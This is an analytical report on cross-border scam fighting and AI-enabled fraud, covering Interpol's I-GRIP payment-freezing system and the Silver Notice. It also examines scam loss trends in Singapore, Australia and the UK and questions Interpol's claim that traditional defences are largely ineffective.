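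At the same summit, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed an accord with voluntary commitments to prevent and detect scams, according to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* (2026). On 3 December, Interpol's members passed a resolution in Hong Kong recommending that countries share more intelligence on AI-enabled crime and work with AI developers to detect it, Xinhua reported.

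Interpol's awareness campaign on deepfakes began on 18 October 2026. Its three short AI-made videos show how criminals use fake faces and voices. Interpol (2026) said that public understanding of this remained low. An earlier Interpol campaign, Think Twice, covered generative AI scams in December 2024 (Interpol, 2024). Interpol doesn't seem to have published evidence on whether people who saw either campaign were less likely to lose money.

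### From a victim's report to a frozen account

Interpol's stop-payment system, Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), gives police in one country a fast way to ask another country to freeze a bank account. Interpol can't freeze accounts itself. The system dates from 2022, when Interpol apparently ran it as the Anti-Money Laundering Rapid Response Protocol.

The process starts when a victim reports the payment to the police or a bank. The police need to know which account received the money, how much it received and when. Their National Central Bureau sends a request over Interpol's network to the bureau in the country where the account is. Authorities there contact the bank, which holds whatever money is left if local law allows it. Returning the money to the victim is a separate step and may require a court order.

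Two days after the Singapore commodity firm reported its $42.3 million loss, the police force's Anti-Scam Centre learned that most of the money had been withheld in Timor-Leste. The response was quick, but the fraudsters had had access to the money for up to six days, well beyond the 72 hours FATF considers critical. I-GRIP worked here partly because they were slow to move the money.

In another case, police in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates used I-GRIP to return $3.91 million in full, according to Interpol's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*.

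| Date of Interpol's statement | Total since January 2022 |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | More than $120 million |
| 2023 | More than $200 million |
| March 2024 | More than $500 million |

The first total comes from Interpol's *Cyber-enabled financial crime*, which describes the money as recovered. In its later statements, Interpol describes the money as intercepted, which doesn't necessarily mean that victims have it back. The March 2024 total works out at roughly $230 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025.

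Interpol gives no newer total in its 2026 assessment, but says I-GRIP handled more than 1,000 requests a year in 2024 and 2025, or about five a year per member country. It doesn't give the share of requests that succeeded or the amount that victims were trying to recover. An Interpol officer said at the 2024 Sibos banking conference that he couldn't yet release statistics on the system's use, according to Finextra's *Sibos*. Without such figures, nobody outside Interpol can tell whether the Timor-Leste case was typical.

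A country can act on a request only if its law lets someone hold a payment quickly. FATF (2026) says its revised standards now require countries to have tools for suspending or freezing payments, which should help. I-GRIP is much less useful when victims pay in cryptocurrency, because there may be no bank to ask. Singapore police called recovery of such losses "virtually impossible", according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025).

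When money has already moved on, countries can use a newer Interpol alert, the Silver Notice, to ask one another to trace criminal assets. *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders* (Leung, 2026) reports that members made the notice permanent on 30 November 2026, after a pilot that traced or identified more than $55 million. Interpol's Secretary General, Valdecy Urquiza, said 99 per cent of criminal assets are never recovered. That figure covers all crime, not just fraud, but it suggests that preventing a payment is worth more than trying to recover it.

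### Singapore

Singapore has the clearest fall in scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports 27.6 per cent fewer scam cases than in 2024 and 17.9 per cent lower losses. Cases and losses both kept falling in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Scam cases | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46,563 | S$652 million |
| 2024 | 51,501 | S$1,112 million |
| 2025 | 37,308 | S$913 million |
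| First half of 2025 | 19,644 | S$500 million |
| First half of 2026 | 16,821 | S$411 million |

On 24 February 2026, FATF cited a 61 per cent rise in Singapore's fraud cases over two years as an example of the spread of fraud. The next day, Singapore's police announced that cases had fallen.

The fall in losses is weaker evidence than it looks. Four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of the 2024 total, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Losses fell by S$199 million the next year, so the absence of four such cases could explain the entire drop. A fair comparison would remove the largest cases from both years, but the fall would still be much less certain. Losses in 2025 were also 40 per cent higher than in 2023.

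Late reports make the fall in losses in 2026 harder to measure. Police first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456 million and revised this to S$500 million a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) gives losses of S$410.6 million for the first half of 2026. That is 18 per cent below the revised 2025 figure, but 10 per cent below the figure police published at the same stage a year earlier.

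But four large thefts can't explain why there were 14,000 fewer cases. Something reduced the number of people who lost money, or at least the number who reported it.

Singapore took so many measures that it's hard to say which ones mattered. From December 2024, banks and telephone companies that had neglected certain duties had to compensate some phishing victims. From July 2025, police could order a bank to block transfers by a customer who refused to believe they were being scammed. Later that year, the government ordered Meta, and then Apple and Google, to act against impersonation on their services. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) attributes the latest fall to several measures, including the orders to the three companies.

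Singapore averaged about 25,750 scam cases per half-year in 2024, then recorded 19,644 in the first half of 2025 and 16,821 in the first half of 2026. About two-thirds of that decline came before the July 2025 law and the orders to technology companies, so those measures cannot have caused most of it. The rules for banks and telephone companies came early enough to have contributed, as did the older police practice of contacting people while they were being scammed. Police said such interventions averted at least S$483 million in losses in 2024, although that figure depends on how much the victims would have paid if police had not contacted them.

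Some fraudsters changed their methods. Cases in which they posed as government officials rose by 123.6 per cent in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). In at least 131 cases, victims bought gold bars and handed them over, which avoids the bank transfer that police would try to freeze, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). Online shopping scams rose by 19.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Marketing-Interactive's *eCommerce scams surge in SG* (2026), but they made up 2 per cent of losses. The total number of cases fell despite these shifts.

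Although there were fewer victims, the median loss rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644 in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). AI could be making each scam more lucrative, but the median would also rise if the new defences mostly stopped small scams, even if nobody lost more than before.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

Reported scam losses in Australia peaked at A$3.1 billion in 2022. In July 2023, the government opened a National Anti-Scam Centre to coordinate police, regulators, banks, phone companies and online platforms. Around the same time, the financial regulator began taking down fake investment websites in large numbers. The centre reported losses of about A$2.7 billion for 2023 and A$2.0 billion for 2024, the latter about a third below the 2022 peak.

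Australians' reported losses fell in those two years, the first two full years after ChatGPT's release. They fell even though Australians were exposed to AI-enabled fraud, since Australia is a wealthy, English-speaking country.

The centre may account for less of the fall in losses than the timing suggests. Governments tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is often better whatever they do. The centre also existed for only half of 2023. Losses fell for a second year, which makes chance a less convincing explanation, but Australian banks were tightening their own checks in the same period.

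Losses rose again in 2025, although the centre was still running. Fraudsters may have adapted to the new defences, or the takedowns may have produced a one-off reduction in losses. AI may have contributed too, but anyone making that case would have to explain why its effect showed up in 2025 and not in the two years before.

Since 7 October 2024, the United Kingdom has required banks to refund people whom fraudsters trick into paying. The rule covers most domestic bank transfers, up to a limit of £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, so a bank that lets money mules open accounts now bears some of the cost, which it could often avoid before.

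According to the trade body UK Finance, losses to this type of fraud were £459.7 million in 2023 and £450.7 million in 2024. In the first half of 2025, the first full half-year under the new rule, losses rose 12 per cent from a year earlier to £257.5 million, while the number of cases fell by 8 per cent.

These totals count what fraudsters took, whether or not banks refunded it, so the rule could help victims greatly without reducing the totals. Some critics feared that people would be more careless if they expected a refund. The fall in cases is mild evidence against that, but the increase in losses shows that the rule hadn't yet made British bank transfers a poor target for fraudsters.

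Fraudsters can also avoid the rule by asking for a card payment, cryptocurrency or a transfer abroad. A broader measure of fraud losses should include some of these cases. Interpol cites City of London Police figures for 2024–25, in which fraud losses rose 33 per cent to about $3.5 billion. But that total is weak evidence of whether reimbursement works, because it includes losses by organisations and many frauds that the rule was never meant to cover, and the rule was in force for only part of the period.

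| Country | Main measure and date | Losses before | Losses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Bank and telephone company duties, December 2024; police power to block transfers, July 2025 | S$1,112 million in 2024 | S$913 million in 2025 |
| Australia | National Anti-Scam Centre, July 2023 | A$3.1 billion in 2022 | A$2.0 billion in 2024, then a rise in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Mandatory reimbursement, October 2024 | About £230 million in the first half of 2024 | £257.5 million in the first half of 2025 |

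### Whether the fraud moved elsewhere

A country can reduce its own losses by becoming a harder target than its neighbours, but worldwide losses won't fall if scammers target other countries instead. A scam centre with translation software may need little more than a new list of telephone numbers to switch from Singapore to another country.

National totals can't show whether fraudsters made up for lost income in Singapore by targeting other countries. Singapore's losses fell by about US$157 million in 2025, while losses reported to the FBI rose by about US$4.3 billion. Even if fraudsters had taken that entire US$157 million from Americans instead, it would account for less than 4 per cent of the American increase. Police could learn more from the target lists and scripts they seize, which would show whether a gang had stopped targeting Singapore and what it did next.

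Raids abroad are another possible explanation for the fall in Singapore's cases. Between February and December 2025, China, Myanmar and Thailand carried out joint operations against scam compounds in Myanmar. According to Interpol, they demolished 635 buildings in KK Park, emptied another compound and detained 14,000 foreigners. The start of these operations fits the timing of the fall quite well. But Australian and American losses rose in the same year, so the raids can be the main explanation only if those compounds were unusually focused on Singapore. That is possible, since many of their workers spoke Chinese.

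### What the trends say about AI

Australia reduced fraud for two years, and Singapore for at least a year and a half, while AI tools became cheaper and better. Neal Jetton, Interpol's cybercrime director, told CNA that criminals "are always going to be able to leverage these technologies quicker" than the police. He may be right, but a country can still reduce fraud when its police are slower to use new technology.

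Singapore's losses fell by 18 per cent in 2025, but this doesn't mean that AI had no effect, because nobody knows what losses would have been without it. If AI had no effect that year, other factors, including better defences, cut losses by 18 per cent. If AI alone would have raised losses by half, those factors must have cut them by 45 per cent, and if it would have doubled them, by 59 per cent.

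Larger supposed effects of AI are harder to reconcile with the record. If AI had multiplied the takings of Singapore's scammers by 4.5 within the year, something else would have had to cut those takings by 82 per cent. Nobody has suggested that Singapore's defences improved that much. A gradual effect, or a large one limited to a few gangs, would be much easier to miss.

Fraud losses fell in Singapore in 2025 but rose in Australia and the United States, even though criminals targeting the three countries can buy much the same AI tools. AI may have pushed up losses in all three, but something else must explain why the trends differed.

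### Are the old defences "largely ineffective"?

Interpol writes in the introduction to its assessment that deepfakes and automated models have made traditional detection methods and prevention messaging "largely ineffective", but it cites no source. Five pages later, it mentions that losses in Singapore had fallen. It also recommends that countries issue clear public warnings with examples of current scams, and seven months later it launched its own videos. Interpol may have meant only that the old warnings need updating, which is a much weaker claim.

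For some warnings, the stronger claim is probably true. Advice to look for spelling mistakes is of little use against a language model, and advice to listen for a robotic voice will fail if people can't tell a cloned voice from a real one, as several experiments suggest. But calling a relative back on their usual number works however good the clone is, and so does the same check when a company verifies a payment.

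Fraud filters that look for clumsy wording will miss more once fraudsters write well, but a bank can still notice that a customer is sending their savings to an account opened last week. Many of Singapore's measures target bank accounts, telephone lines and websites, which fraudsters need however persuasive their messages are. Some of these defences use automated analysis, so Singapore's record is compatible with Interpol's advice to adopt "AI-driven defence mechanisms", but it fits poorly with the idea that little besides AI works.

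The effect of public warnings is harder to judge. Singapore's police say the 2025 figures suggest that public education played a role, but the country introduced warnings, blocking and new powers together, so the totals don't show the effect of each. During First Light 2026, police outreach in Macao stopped one victim from paying, according to Interpol, but one case doesn't show how often warnings work.

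A bank could test at little cost whether a new warning reduces fraud. It could show the new warning to a randomly chosen half of the customers who are about to pay an unfamiliar account, show the existing warning to the rest, and count how many in each group later report a fraud. Interpol's deepfake videos would be easy to test in the same way.
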